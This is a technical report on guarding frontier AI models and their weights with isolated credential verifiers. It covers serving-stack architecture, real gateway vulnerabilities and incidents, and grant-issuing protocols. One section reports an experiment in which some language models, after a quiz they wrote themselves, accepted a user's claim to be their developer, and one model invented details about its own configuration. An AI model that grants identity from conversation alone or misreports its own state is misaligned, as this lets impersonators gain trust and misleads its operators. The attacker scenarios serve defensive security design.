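# Isolated verification of access credentials for frontier AI models and their weights

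## What is an access credential, and where is it checked?

Isolated verification of access credentials guards an AI model by having a small component, separate from the serving stack, decide who may use the model. The serving stack is the large, often-changed software that receives requests, schedules them, runs the model and returns the output. An access credential is the evidence that a person, program or machine presents to obtain access, such as an API key (a secret string that a customer's program sends with each request), a digital signature, or a hardware-signed report of what software a server has started. A component that checks credentials counts as an isolated verifier if compromised serving software cannot cross the boundary around it.

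The approach matters most for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Their developers mostly sell the use of a model and keep private its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The subject has no single founding paper. It draws on military research on operating systems in the 1970s, hardware that protects cryptographic keys, and the newer field of confidential computing, which protects data while a processor works on it. Some of these parts are on sale and others exist only as descriptions, so whether a design is available matters as much as its logic.

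### The path of a request

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, divide a commercial model service into five layers and place the check on callers in the interface layer, where a gateway authenticates them, limits their request rate and bills them. The inference runtime behind the gateway mixes requests from many customers on shared accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic.

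Intel's *Inference Request Flow* traces a request through a platform built around vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server. The client opens an encrypted connection and sends a prompt, the name of a model and a token. An outer gateway decrypts the request and checks the token. If the token is invalid, the gateway returns an error. Otherwise it forwards the request, over plain HTTP inside the cluster, to an inner gateway, which uses the model's name to select a route. The inner gateway then queries a scheduler, which compares the load on the running copies of the model and returns the address of one. The prompt goes to that copy. In an alternative configuration, the outer gateway passes the credential along unchecked, and a proxy called LiteLLM looks it up in a database. In both configurations, one program checks the credential once, near the start of the path, and Intel lists no further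 check before the request reaches the accelerator.

According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, the inference server has an API server process that turns text into tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), an engine process that schedules the work, and one worker process per GPU that loads the weights and computes with them. For a model with 405 billion parameters and roughly 810 gigabytes of weights, vLLM gives the example of sixteen GPUs that each load about 50 gigabytes. In an ordinary deployment, those shares sit unencrypted in GPU memory, and the worker processes read them from storage that the host machine can also read. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the same division in Anthropic's own service, where both the API server and the inference server handle users' text unencrypted, but only the inference server receives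 the weights.

The check is therefore at one end of the path and the weights are at the other. vLLM can also check a key itself, but vLLM's *Security* warns operators not to rely on this alone, because the check covers only certain web addresses on the server. Without a key, a caller can still run the same model through `/invocations` and, where the server offers it, change the weights through `/update_weights`. *Security* recommends putting a proxy in front of the server to block all but a short list of addresses, which moves the check back to the front of the path.

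### Three kinds of access

The most common kind of access is permission to run the model by sending prompts and receiving outputs. The credential is typically an API key or a short-lived token. Anyone who steals one can use the model at the customer's expense until the provider revokes it.

Some providers also train a model to refuse certain work, such as finding software vulnerabilities, or filter it out, and then lift the restriction for customers they have vetted. The credential for restricted capabilities is usually an ordinary key linked to a special record, such as an account the provider has approved. A vetted customer's key looks like any other but is worth far more to a thief. Permission could also be tied to each request. Anthropic mentions a possible later safeguard in which the hardware-protected part of its system would run a prompt only if a safety classifier (a program that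 judges whether the prompt is harmful) has signed it.

Requests to read or load the weights usually come from machines, such as an inference server starting up, though a few engineers also need access. The typical credential is an attestation report, a hardware-signed statement of what software the machine has started, sometimes combined with approvals from named people. Theft of the weights is much more serious than theft of an API key, which the provider can cancel within minutes. Nobody can revoke a copy of the weights, and the thief can run it on any suitable hardware without a gateway and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

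### Identity, permission and proof

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether they are allowed to make it. Red Hat's *Enabling authentication and authorization for an LLM inference service* shows the difference with an example. An administrator creates a service account, which is an identity for a program, and then a role that permits access to one named model service. The administrator binds the role to the account and issues a token that lasts an hour. The token authenticates the program, and the role authorizes it. If the administrator deletes the binding, the token still identifies the account but no longer gives it access to the model service.

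The token in this example is a bearer token, which means it works for whoever holds it. It is also a JSON Web Token, a short text that carries the issuer's signature. The signature lets the gateway detect a forged or altered token, but it proves nothing about the caller, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. Any program that handles the request once it has been decrypted can copy the token.

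A signature made with the caller's own private key closes that gap. The caller keeps a private key *sk* and registers the matching public key *pk* with the service. For each request *m*, which includes the time and a number never used before, the caller computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and the service tests whether Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) holds. An eavesdropper who records *m* and *s* can't use them for a different request, because any change to *m* makes the test fail. If he resends the same request, the service can reject it for its repeated number, provided that it keeps track of the numbers it has seen. The service needs only *pk*, which isn't secret, so an attacker who breaks in there finds nothing he can use to impersonate the caller. However, the caller now has to guard a private key and maintain signing code.

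Signatures protect the customer's identity, but they do little to protect the model if an intruder controls the machine that runs Verify, because the intruder can ignore the result.

### Decision and enforcement

Deciding whether to allow a request is separate from enforcing that decision, which means making it impossible to proceed without approval. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, similarly distinguishes the rules that specify who may do what from the mechanism that enforces them.

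Serving software already separates deciding how to handle a request from enforcing that decision, though it does so for speed. Red Hat (2026) describes a gateway program, Envoy, that pauses each request, queries the scheduler over the network, and forwards the request to the server the scheduler picked. The operator has to choose what happens if the scheduler does not respond. Under the setting `FailOpen`, Envoy forwards the request using ordinary load balancing. Under `FailClose`, Envoy drops it. Red Hat's example and Intel's platform both use `FailOpen`, which is sensible for a scheduler because losing it only makes serving somewhat less efficient. On a credential check, the same setting would admit everyone once an attacker crashed the checker.

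`FailClose` has its own limit because Envoy itself drops the requests. An intruder who has taken over Envoy can forward any request, whatever another component decided. Encryption enforces a refusal more firmly. If the stored weights are encrypted and only the verifier can release the key, the server cannot run the model when the verifier refuses. This works very well for loading weights but much less well for single requests, because the weights are already in memory when a request arrives and the server can compute an answer for anyone.

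### The reference monitor

The idea of a small, separate checker goes back to Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Under this proposal, the mechanism must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

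The demands depend on one another, as Anderson showed with Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system read and wrote files for the program, mostly with the memory check suspended. Any code that runs without the check has to count as part of the security mechanism, so nearly the whole operating system did. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and test teams had already broken into it several times.

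A modern serving stack has the same weaknesses. vLLM doesn't check the key on requests to `/invocations`, so the check is not always invoked. Operators can also load plugins that add new web addresses to the server. vLLM's documentation warns that a malicious or faulty plugin can silently replace a built-in address, so operators must treat every plugin as trusted code. The stack is also large. vLLM supports more than fifty types of model, each with its own initialization code, and it is one of several programs on the request's path.

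The analogy with Anderson's 1972 mechanism is inexact in two ways. His mechanism was to check every reference to memory, whereas a credential verifier sees much coarser events, such as an API request or a server requesting a decryption key, and cannot follow the data afterwards. Identifying users is also a large part of a credential verifier's job, but Anderson took it for granted and left it to other measures.

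### Hardware for the boundary

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that keeps cryptographic keys inside and performs only a fixed set of operations with them. A program sends it data and gets back a signature or decrypted text. Banks and the authorities that issue website certificates have used HSMs for decades. An intruder on the attached computer can request signatures while he has access, but he cannot copy the key. An HSM has far too little computing power to run a large language model, so it can protect keys and access decisions but not inference.

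A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor protects, so that the machine's operator and operating system should be unable to read its memory. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the common form, in which the processor encrypts the memory of an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others). Intel and AMD sell processors that do this. The GPU also needs protection. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a scheme for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips in which the processor encrypts the weights before they move to the GPU, and the GPU decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory once it has verified the environment.

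Running a whole serving stack inside a TEE keeps the cloud company out, but not an intruder who exploits a bug in the stack. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code inside the protected virtual machine among the threats that confidential computing does not cover, along with physical attack and a compromised administrator of the key-release system.

Attestation is how a machine shows a remote party what software it is running. As each stage of software starts, a security chip computes a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes) and combines this with a running value: new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage). The chip signs the final value, and the remote party compares it with the value that approved software would produce. In Anthropic's design, a keyserver makes this comparison before it releases any decryption key. A valid attestation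 shows that the machine started the expected software, but not that the software is free of bugs.

These parts are at different stages of use in AI services. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes Apple's Private Cloud Compute as deployed and Google's Private AI Compute as hard to verify because outsiders cannot inspect the code. It calls Anthropic's paper a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy. In June 2025, Anthropic called the work early research, though it was already building a version. In that version, most of the inference server stays untrusted, and a small loader in a separate virtual machine is the only software that handles decrypted weights.

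### The assumed attacker

This report assumes an attacker who fully controls the serving stack. He can run any code on the gateways, API servers, schedulers and inference servers, read their memory and storage, and rewrite their logs. He can also copy every credential that passes through them and send the verifier any message, including old ones. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) described an attacker in the same position on the computers of the time. With supervisory control, he could reach any data or program, including the file that listed the authorized users, often with their passwords. The study's panel did not care whether he was a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee, and the difference doesn't affect the design of a verifier either.

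The ordinary request path protects none of the three kinds of access against this attacker. He can skip the key check, mark his own requests as coming from a vetted customer, and read the weights out of memory on the inference server. A component counts as outside his control only if a boundary separates it from the stack, as with Anthropic's loader or an HSM. He is assumed to be unable to break sound cryptography, and to start out neither inside the verifier nor in control of its hardware. Even so, no verifier can stop him from switching the service off.

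## What goes wrong when the serving stack checks credentials itself?

Evidence on failed credential checks comes mostly from security advisories, incident reports and the press, because academic research on model services has concentrated on other attacks. Zhou and colleagues sorted 120 studies by six classes of attacker, none of which is defined by a stolen credential. Some of the recorded failures were bugs in the check, while in others the check worked as designed but admitted the wrong person. An isolated verifier would have stopped only some of these failures.

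### Bugs in the check

vLLM's built-in check compares the API key in each request with the key that the operator has set. Before version 0.11.0rc2, this comparison took longer the more characters the caller had right, according to the CVE Program's *vLLM vulnerable to timing attack at bearer auth* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. An attacker who timed many attempts could work out the key one character at a time.

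This greatly reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs. A key of *n* characters from an alphabet of *k* has *k*^*n* possible values, and an attacker who learns only whether the whole key is right may have to try all of them. If he can tell each time he gets one more character right, he needs at most *k* × *n* guesses. For a key of 32 case-sensitive letters and digits, that cuts the maximum from about 2 × 10^57 guesses to 1,984. In practice he has to repeat each guess many times, because the time difference is tiny and network delays vary by far more. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and as of October 2025 the entry listed no known exploitation.

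Moving the same comparison into an isolated verifier would not have stopped the leak, because the attacker only sends ordinary requests and times the replies. The usual fix is a line or two of code that makes the comparison take the same time whatever the caller sends. Request signatures remove the problem altogether, because the server then has no secret to leak.

A worse bug came to light in April 2026 in LiteLLM, the proxy that Intel's platform can use to look up credentials. Many organizations run LiteLLM as a single gateway to several AI companies. Their programs present a "virtual key" issued by the operator, and LiteLLM forwards each request with the operator's real key for OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. LiteLLM checks virtual keys by querying a database. OSV's *LiteLLM has SQL Injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026) reports that LiteLLM put the caller's key into the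 text of the query instead of passing it separately. A caller could therefore send database commands in place of a key, and the database would run them.

An attacker needed no valid key, because the database query ran before LiteLLM decided whether to admit them. They could read the database and might have been able to change it. The flaw was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity and affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. It was easy to overlook because the crafted key reached the query through the error-handling code. Operators who couldn't upgrade could block the attack by turning off error logs.

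In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaffer, credit an outside report made through the company's bug bounty programme. They add that the practical impact depends on how an operator has set up the gateway, including its database permissions. In *CVE-2026-42208*, Clark (2026), who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours after the advisory entered GitHub's global database. LiteLLM had published the advisory on its own page four days before it entered that database, so defenders who watched the page had more than five days to respond before the first recorded attempt.

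The attacker went straight to the three tables that hold secrets: the virtual keys, the real provider keys, and the gateway's settings, which typically include the master key. He ignored the tables of users and teams. Clark saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards, and concludes that the attacker either failed to get a working one or chose not to use it. According to the CVE Program, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May.

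An isolated verifier with the same faulty query would have had the same vulnerability inside its boundary, but it would still have limited the damage, because a component that only checks callers doesn't need the provider keys. The injected commands could reach those keys only because LiteLLM kept everything in one database. A smaller program with one job is also easier to review, so such a mistake is less likely, though still possible.

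### A gateway full of keys

Gateways like LiteLLM are attractive targets because they collect keys. Clark notes that a single database entry often holds an OpenAI key with a monthly spending limit in the tens of thousands of dollars, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a credential for Amazon's cloud. By default, a stolen virtual key works from any internet address.

On 24 March 2026, a month before the database flaw became widely known, attackers tried to steal such keys another way, by publishing two malicious versions of LiteLLM (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched the machine for cloud credentials, login keys for other servers, database passwords and environment variables (settings where programs often keep API keys). It encrypted what it found and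 sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the attack on LiteLLM to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's automated builds. The build system was not set to use a specific version of Trivy, and it picked up one that attackers had compromised. Every step of the build shared one environment, which stored the long-lived credentials for publishing releases as plain settings. The scanner had no use for these credentials but could read them, so the attackers did not need to break LiteLLM's credential check.

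Estimates of the exposure time and the number of downloads differ widely. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Both totals overstate the number of victims, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected, because it uses a fixed version of every component.

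On an affected gateway, a separate verifier would have kept its own keys safe, because the malicious code could copy only what it could read on the machine. The provider keys would still have been exposed, because they are bearer tokens and the gateway needs a readable copy to send with every request. An HSM can sign with a key that never leaves the device, but it has to release a bearer token for the gateway to use it. To protect the provider keys, an operator would need another small component that adds them to outgoing requests, or providers that accept signatures instead.

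The clean-up also shows that checking where software came from reveals little about its bugs. After the attack, LiteLLM compared older releases with its public source code, searched them for traces of the malware, and listed them as clean. Dholakia and Jaff added that their investigation had so far found no way to attack the proxy without a credential. But the list included 1.81.16, the first version with the database flaw. The new release after the attack, 1.83.0, had the flaw too. The releases matched the source code, but the source code contained the flaw, which attestation would not have revealed either.

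According to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE* (2026), another LiteLLM flaw let any user with a valid credential run commands of their choice on the gateway's machine. An isolated verifier is meant to withstand an intruder with this access. The flaw was in two web addresses for previewing a connection to an outside tool server, which accepted a full server configuration from the caller. NIST, the US standards institute, records that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June 2026.

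When the gateway also makes the access decision, an intruder who can run commands there can approve anyone. If a separate verifier made the decision, he could no longer issue himself new keys or make himself an administrator. He could still copy the bearer tokens in passing requests and use them until they expired. He could also send prompts directly to the inference servers, unless those servers also required proof of the verifier's approval.

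### A stolen signing key

A thief who copies the key a service uses to sign its tokens can impersonate any of its users, whereas a stolen API key exposes only one customer. In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China forged tokens with a Microsoft signing key for consumer accounts and read the email of senior US officials. The attack also depended on a fault in Microsoft's mail service, which accepted tokens signed with the consumer key for government and business accounts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. Microsoft has since moved its token signing keys into HSMs.

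Isolated hardware would probably have made a large difference here. If the key had existed only inside an HSM, the group could not have copied it and forged tokens whenever it liked. It would have had to break into Microsoft's signing system and request each token from the HSM, and it could have forged no more tokens once Microsoft removed it from that system. This assumes that the group copied the key from somewhere readable, which is likely but unproven. Even with an HSM, the mail service would still have accepted a consumer token for a government mailbox. An AI gateway that accepts signed tokens, such as the one in Red Hat's example, also depends on the secrecy of the issuer's key and on its own rules about which key may sign for whom.

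### Valid access in the wrong hands

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to a few companies because it thought the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the release plan. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had reportedly avoided using the model for cybersecurity work.

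According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in using the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They used details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to locate the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, also reports that they guessed where the model was. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, quotes a commentator's second-hand claim that changing a model name had been enough. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment.

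The Mercor breach may have resulted from the malicious LiteLLM releases. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* links the two. If that account is right, a malicious gateway package helped unauthorized users find a restricted model at a different company, but several steps in the account rest on allegations.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes a similar incident, which The Next Web summarizes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April that a few contractors at its data-labeling companies had obtained an API key through a security flaw. They used the key to run models that their assignments didn't cover. This access remained open for several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that normally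 block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data.

These are probably two accounts of one event. Both involve contractors, the same model and the same month, and in both the damage was limited to the vendors. But The Next Web doesn't connect them, and some details differ. The press described a contractor's existing credentials and a guessed location, while the Risk Report describes a flaw that yielded a key.

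That difference affects which control would have stopped them. If the contractor's credentials were valid and opened any model whose name the group could guess, authentication had worked and authorization was missing. A rule that tied each credential to named models would have kept them out, and an ordinary gateway could have enforced it just as well as an isolated verifier. If a flaw issued a key that nobody had approved, a separate issuer that required a recorded approval might have refused, but this is a guess without a public description of the flaw. A credential tied to the contractor's own device would also have been harder to share on a forum than a bearer key, although the contractor could still have relayed other people's prompts.

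The Risk Report also describes a much larger lapse in controlling access to restricted capabilities. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges with its models. A flag intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had screened these people, often weakly. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts. It marked 1,197 as high-risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read 92 of them and found no clearly concerning misuse.

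In effect, one setting gave 50,000 people an exemption with no end date. If the serving stack had required a short-lived grant for the exemption, signed by a verifier and naming who it covered, someone would have had to renew it repeatedly over those eleven months and could have noticed the mistake each time. The mistake could still have gone unnoticed, because a verifier enforces whatever policy its owners give it, and Anthropic's first risk assessment in February 2026 had not considered these platforms.

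According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic has also seen attackers use an ordinary customer's compromised account or API key against that customer's own systems, data, employees or clients. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests, because each request seemed harmless on its own. A thief can also sell a stolen key, because a bearer token works equally well for the buyer. Clark advises gateway operators to check their providers' bills for traffic from unfamiliar addresses, and considers use of the master key from an unexpected address the most reliable sign that someone is profiting from it.

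An isolated verifier that accepts bearer keys would admit all of these callers, because a bearer key works for anyone who holds it. Requiring signatures from a private key kept in the customer's own hardware would make theft much harder. But a thief who controls the customer's computer could still sign from there, and the provider would again have to look for suspicious patterns over time.

### A language model as the judge of identity

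Language models increasingly act as agents that run programs, read company data and change settings for users. An agent therefore has to know who is instructing it, and a careless developer may let the model infer this from the conversation. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested what happens when a user asks a model to verify an identity claim using a method the model chooses.

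The experimenters ran the test on ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. In the four hosted services, the user first claimed to have been on the team that developed the model and asked whether it could confirm this from the conversation alone. The user then asked for ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user, answered them, and asked for one of three verdicts: Verified, Not Verified or Cannot Verify. The experimenters prepared the answers from public information about the model family and general engineering knowledge. They never supplied a login, a signature or other outside evidence. They ran Llama on a local Windows computer and gave it a longer version of the test, with extra questions about its internal state.

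All five models rejected the bare claim. Claude then refused to write a test, saying it could not check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but said good answers would show knowledge, not identity, and returned Cannot Verify. Qwen and Mistral wrote the questions, graded the answers and returned Verified. Qwen then welcomed the user back and offered to help with the codebase. Llama also accepted the user as its developer, then claimed to see details of its own configuration, some of which conflicted with the computer it was running on.

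The procedure is circular because the same model writes the question and judges the user's answer. Harder questions don't help, because the user can get the answers from public documents, a leak or another language model. Even a perfect score shows only that the user knew the answers or could get them.

None of the false verdicts in the experiment led to any actual access. Llama still refused to reveal server names and API keys. The evidence for Qwen and Mistral is weaker, because Abbas and Xu asked the models whether the new status changed their permissions, and both answered that it did not. The study shows that the failure can happen but gives no reliable estimate of how often. It reports no repeated runs, so the split between the models could change with another attempt or different wording.

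The model's verdict becomes dangerous when an application stores it. Suppose an agent summarizes a long conversation for its own later use and the summary contains `role=developer, status=verified`. A later step may treat this as fact and grant access to a tool, although the model is its only source. Abbas and Xu did not observe this happening, but they propose a rule that would prevent it. If *I*(*t*) is the trusted identity after turn *t*, then *I*(*t*+1) = *I*(*t*) unless an external authenticator has supplied a validated statement. The stored identity should also include its issuer, level of assurance and expiry date, and generated text must not be able to set or change the issuer or the level of assurance.

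A model's output must never change which user the system has identified, because that output depends on text the user controls. If it could, any user could try to log in as someone else by persuading the model to produce the right sentence. An isolated verifier prevents this as long as the application accepts identity from no other source. An ordinary login service also prevents it, provided that the model cannot write to the service's records. The isolated verifier becomes necessary when an attacker controls the application itself.

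Across the main cases, moving the check into an isolated verifier would have had these effects:

| Case | What failed | Would an isolated verifier have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM timing leak | The comparison of keys | No. The same code would leak from inside the boundary. |
| LiteLLM database flaw | The query that looks up keys | Partly. The bug could recur, but the provider keys could be elsewhere. |
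| Malicious LiteLLM releases | The build system | Partly. The verifier's own keys would be safe, but bearer tokens on the gateway would not. |
| LiteLLM command flaw | The gateway's machine | Mostly. The intruder could not approve new access, but could reuse copied tokens. |
| Storm-0558 | Custody of the signing key, and the mail service's rules | Probably, if the group copied the key. The mail service would need its own fix. |
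| Mythos Preview | Permission for each model, or the issue of keys | Uncertain. Stricter permissions might have sufficed. |
| Stolen customer keys | The customer's custody of the key | No, as long as the service accepts bearer tokens. |
| Self-issued authentication | The model's judgement of identity | Yes, but an ordinary external login would also work. |

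## How does an isolated verifier work?

An isolated verifier checks a credential and returns a response. The type of response determines how much protection remains once an attacker controls the serving stack. In the weakest design, the verifier returns only yes or no. In a stronger one, it returns a short-lived signed grant that allows a named party to perform a specific action until a stated time. The verifier can instead release a key that the server needs, or keep the key and perform the protected operation itself.

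| Design | What the server receives | What an attacker who controls the server can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | One bit | Ignore the answer |
| Signed grant | A statement he cannot forge | Ignore it, unless another trusted component also checks it |
| Key release | A key | Nothing that needs the key before its release, but anything afterwards |
| Protected operation | Only the result | Request permitted operations for as long as he has access |

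Three older systems show how this kind of isolation works. The honeychecker, a proposal for protecting passwords, returns a yes or a no. Kerberos, a network login system, issues grants of access. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, keeps its private keys in a small privileged process that uses them on request.

### A yes or a no

Websites usually store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A thief who copies the hashes can still guess passwords on his own computer until one matches a hash. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed a way to detect such a theft. The website would store several hashes for each user (they recommend 20), one for the real password and the rest for decoys called honeywords. A separate, hardened computer called the honeychecker would hold the only record of which hash belongs to the real password.

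When someone tries to log in as user *i*, the website hashes the password and looks for the hash in that user's list. If it isn't there, the website refuses the login. If it is at position *j*, the website sends the honeychecker the command `Check: i, j`. The honeychecker compares *j* with the position it has stored and raises an alarm if they differ, because hardly anyone types a decoy without having cracked the stolen file. A thief who has cracked all 20 passwords but can't tell which one is real has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

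The only other command, `Set: i, j`, stores a new position when a user changes their password. Juels and Rivest kept the interface this simple so that an operator could realistically harden the machine behind it. The honeychecker never receives passwords or hashes, so a thief who copied its whole database would only remove the protection that the decoys add. A verifier for an AI service can also limit what a theft would expose by storing only customers' public keys.

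The proposal assumes that the thief copies the file and leaves. Juels and Rivest concede that an intruder who can modify the login routine may escape detection after his first attempt. In an AI service, the equivalent routine would contain a line such as this:

`if verifier.approves(credential): run_model(prompt)`

An attacker who controls the server can bypass the verifier, however well isolated it is, by deleting the condition that checks the verifier's result and leaving the rest of the server's code in place.

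The honeychecker can send a silent alarm to an administrator and leave the login decision to the website. This catches an attacker who tries stolen passwords while the website still reports each attempt, but it fails once the attacker turns off the reports.

### What makes a refusal binding

Signing the verifier's answer doesn't help if only the server checks the signature. An attacker who controls the server can't forge an approval, but he can remove the check and run the model without approval.

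The server has to obey a refusal in two situations. In one, the verifier holds something the server needs but doesn't have, such as the key to encrypted weights. In the other, a second trusted component, the enforcer, controls access to the model and will not run it without a valid grant. The enforcer could be a small program that alone can send work to the accelerators. It has to meet Anderson's 1972 requirements for a reference monitor, including that nobody can bypass it. If the server has another path to the accelerators, it can still run the model without a grant.

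Whatever the verifier withholds must also be necessary for the attacker's goal. Suppose customers encrypt their prompts and only the verifier can release the key to read them. An attacker on the server then can't read a customer's prompt without the verifier's approval, but he can still type his own unencrypted prompt and run the model on it. The design protects customers' privacy without controlling who uses the model.

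### Kerberos and the expiring ticket

*Kerberos* (Steiner, Neuman and Schiller, 1988) describes the login system of Project Athena, MIT's campus computer network. Users had complete control of their workstations and could restart them with their own software, so a mail or file server couldn't rely on a workstation to identify its user. Kerberos moved the proof of identity to a few physically secure authentication servers. It went into production in September 1986, and from January 1987 it was the only means of authentication for the project's 5,000 users, 650 workstations and 65 servers.

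A user who wants to reach a server first obtains a ticket for it. In the notation of the paper, a ticket for client *c* to use server *s* is

{*s*, *c*, *addr*, *timestamp*, *life*, *K*(*s*,*c*)} *K*(*s*)

A Kerberos ticket contains the names of the client and server, the client's network address, the time of issue, a lifetime and a new session key *K*(*s*,*c*). Kerberos encrypts all this with *K*(*s*), a key that only Kerberos and the server have, so the client can carry the ticket but can't read or alter it. The client receives its own copy of the session key separately.

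A ticket works many times until it expires, so an eavesdropper could copy it from the network and reuse it. To prevent this, the client sends an authenticator with the ticket, {*c*, *addr*, *timestamp*} *K*(*s*,*c*), and makes a new one for each use. The server decrypts the ticket, takes out the session key, uses it to decrypt the authenticator, and compares the names, addresses and times. A thief who has only the ticket can't make a fresh authenticator without the session key, so the ticket can't be used alone the way a bearer token can.

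This design protects the network from a dishonest client much better than it protects a server's contents from an intruder on that server. *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005), the standard for the current version, makes the application server ultimately responsible for accepting or rejecting a client. An intruder who controls a file server can therefore give its files to anyone, with or without a ticket. But he can't use that server's key to impersonate users to other servers.

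The standard also warns services not to treat a ticket as permission. An AI service would make that mistake if it let every authenticated customer use every model.

Kerberos encrypts a ticket with the same key that the server uses to read it, so an intruder who steals the key can also make tickets for that server. Grants for an AI service should carry public-key signatures instead. The enforcer then needs only the verifier's public key, with which it can check that a grant is genuine but cannot create one. Neither approach protects against a break-in at the issuer. Neuman and colleagues note that a breach of the authentication server compromises every server that relies on it and every user registered there.

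### Issuing a grant, step by step

The protocol below is an illustration that combines the expiring tickets of Kerberos with public-key signatures. Most of its parts also appear in *Agent Authenticator* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026), which proposes how AI agents should log in to services such as code hosts. No full implementation of that proposal exists yet.

1. The client sends the verifier its name *c* and asks to use model *M* at tier *t*, for example ordinary or restricted capabilities. The verifier replies with a challenge *n*, a random number that it has never used before.
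2. The client computes *H*(*r*), the hash of the request *r* that it wants to run. It signs the challenge, the verifier's name, *M*, *t* and *H*(*r*) with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The verifier looks up *c* in its own records, finds the matching public key, tests the signature and marks *n* as used.
4. The verifier applies its policy. It checks that the account is active, that *c* may use *M* at tier *t*, and that any required human approval is on record.
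5. The verifier signs a grant *g* = (*c*, *M*, *t*, *H*(*r*), *E*, *u*, *e*), in which *E* names the enforcer that may accept it, *u* is a serial number and *e* is the time of expiry.
6. The client sends *r* and *g* to the serving stack, which passes them to the enforcer. The enforcer tests the verifier's signature, hashes the request again, compares every field with what it is about to run, and only then starts the model.

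The challenge in step 1 stops an attacker from recording a client's proof and sending it to the verifier again later. The verifier's name in step 2 stops him from setting up a false verifier, collecting a proof there and presenting it to the real one. Each field of the grant prevents a different misuse:

| Field | Attack that it prevents |
|---|---|
| Client | Another customer passes off the grant as his own. The enforcer must also ask for the client's signature. |
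| Model | An attacker uses approval for an ordinary model to run a restricted one. |
| Tier | The server marks an ordinary customer's request as coming from a vetted one. |
| Request hash | The server replaces the approved prompt with the attacker's. |
| Enforcer | An attacker takes a grant for a test system and uses it on the live service. |
| Serial number | An attacker runs the same request repeatedly on one grant. |
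| Expiry | An attacker uses an old grant long after copying it, or after the operator has cancelled the customer's access. |

The model field would have blocked the simplest version of the Mythos Preview incident, provided that the policy in step 4 was right.

The request hash must cover everything that affects the model's answer, including attached files, settings and the list of tools. Serving software often adds instructions to a customer's prompt, and if it does so after the client has computed the hash, the enforcer will reject the request. If the hash covers only the customer's part, an attacker can put instructions in the rest. One solution is for the enforcer to add the standard instructions itself. The verifier also can't judge whether the prompt is harmful, because it sees only the hash.

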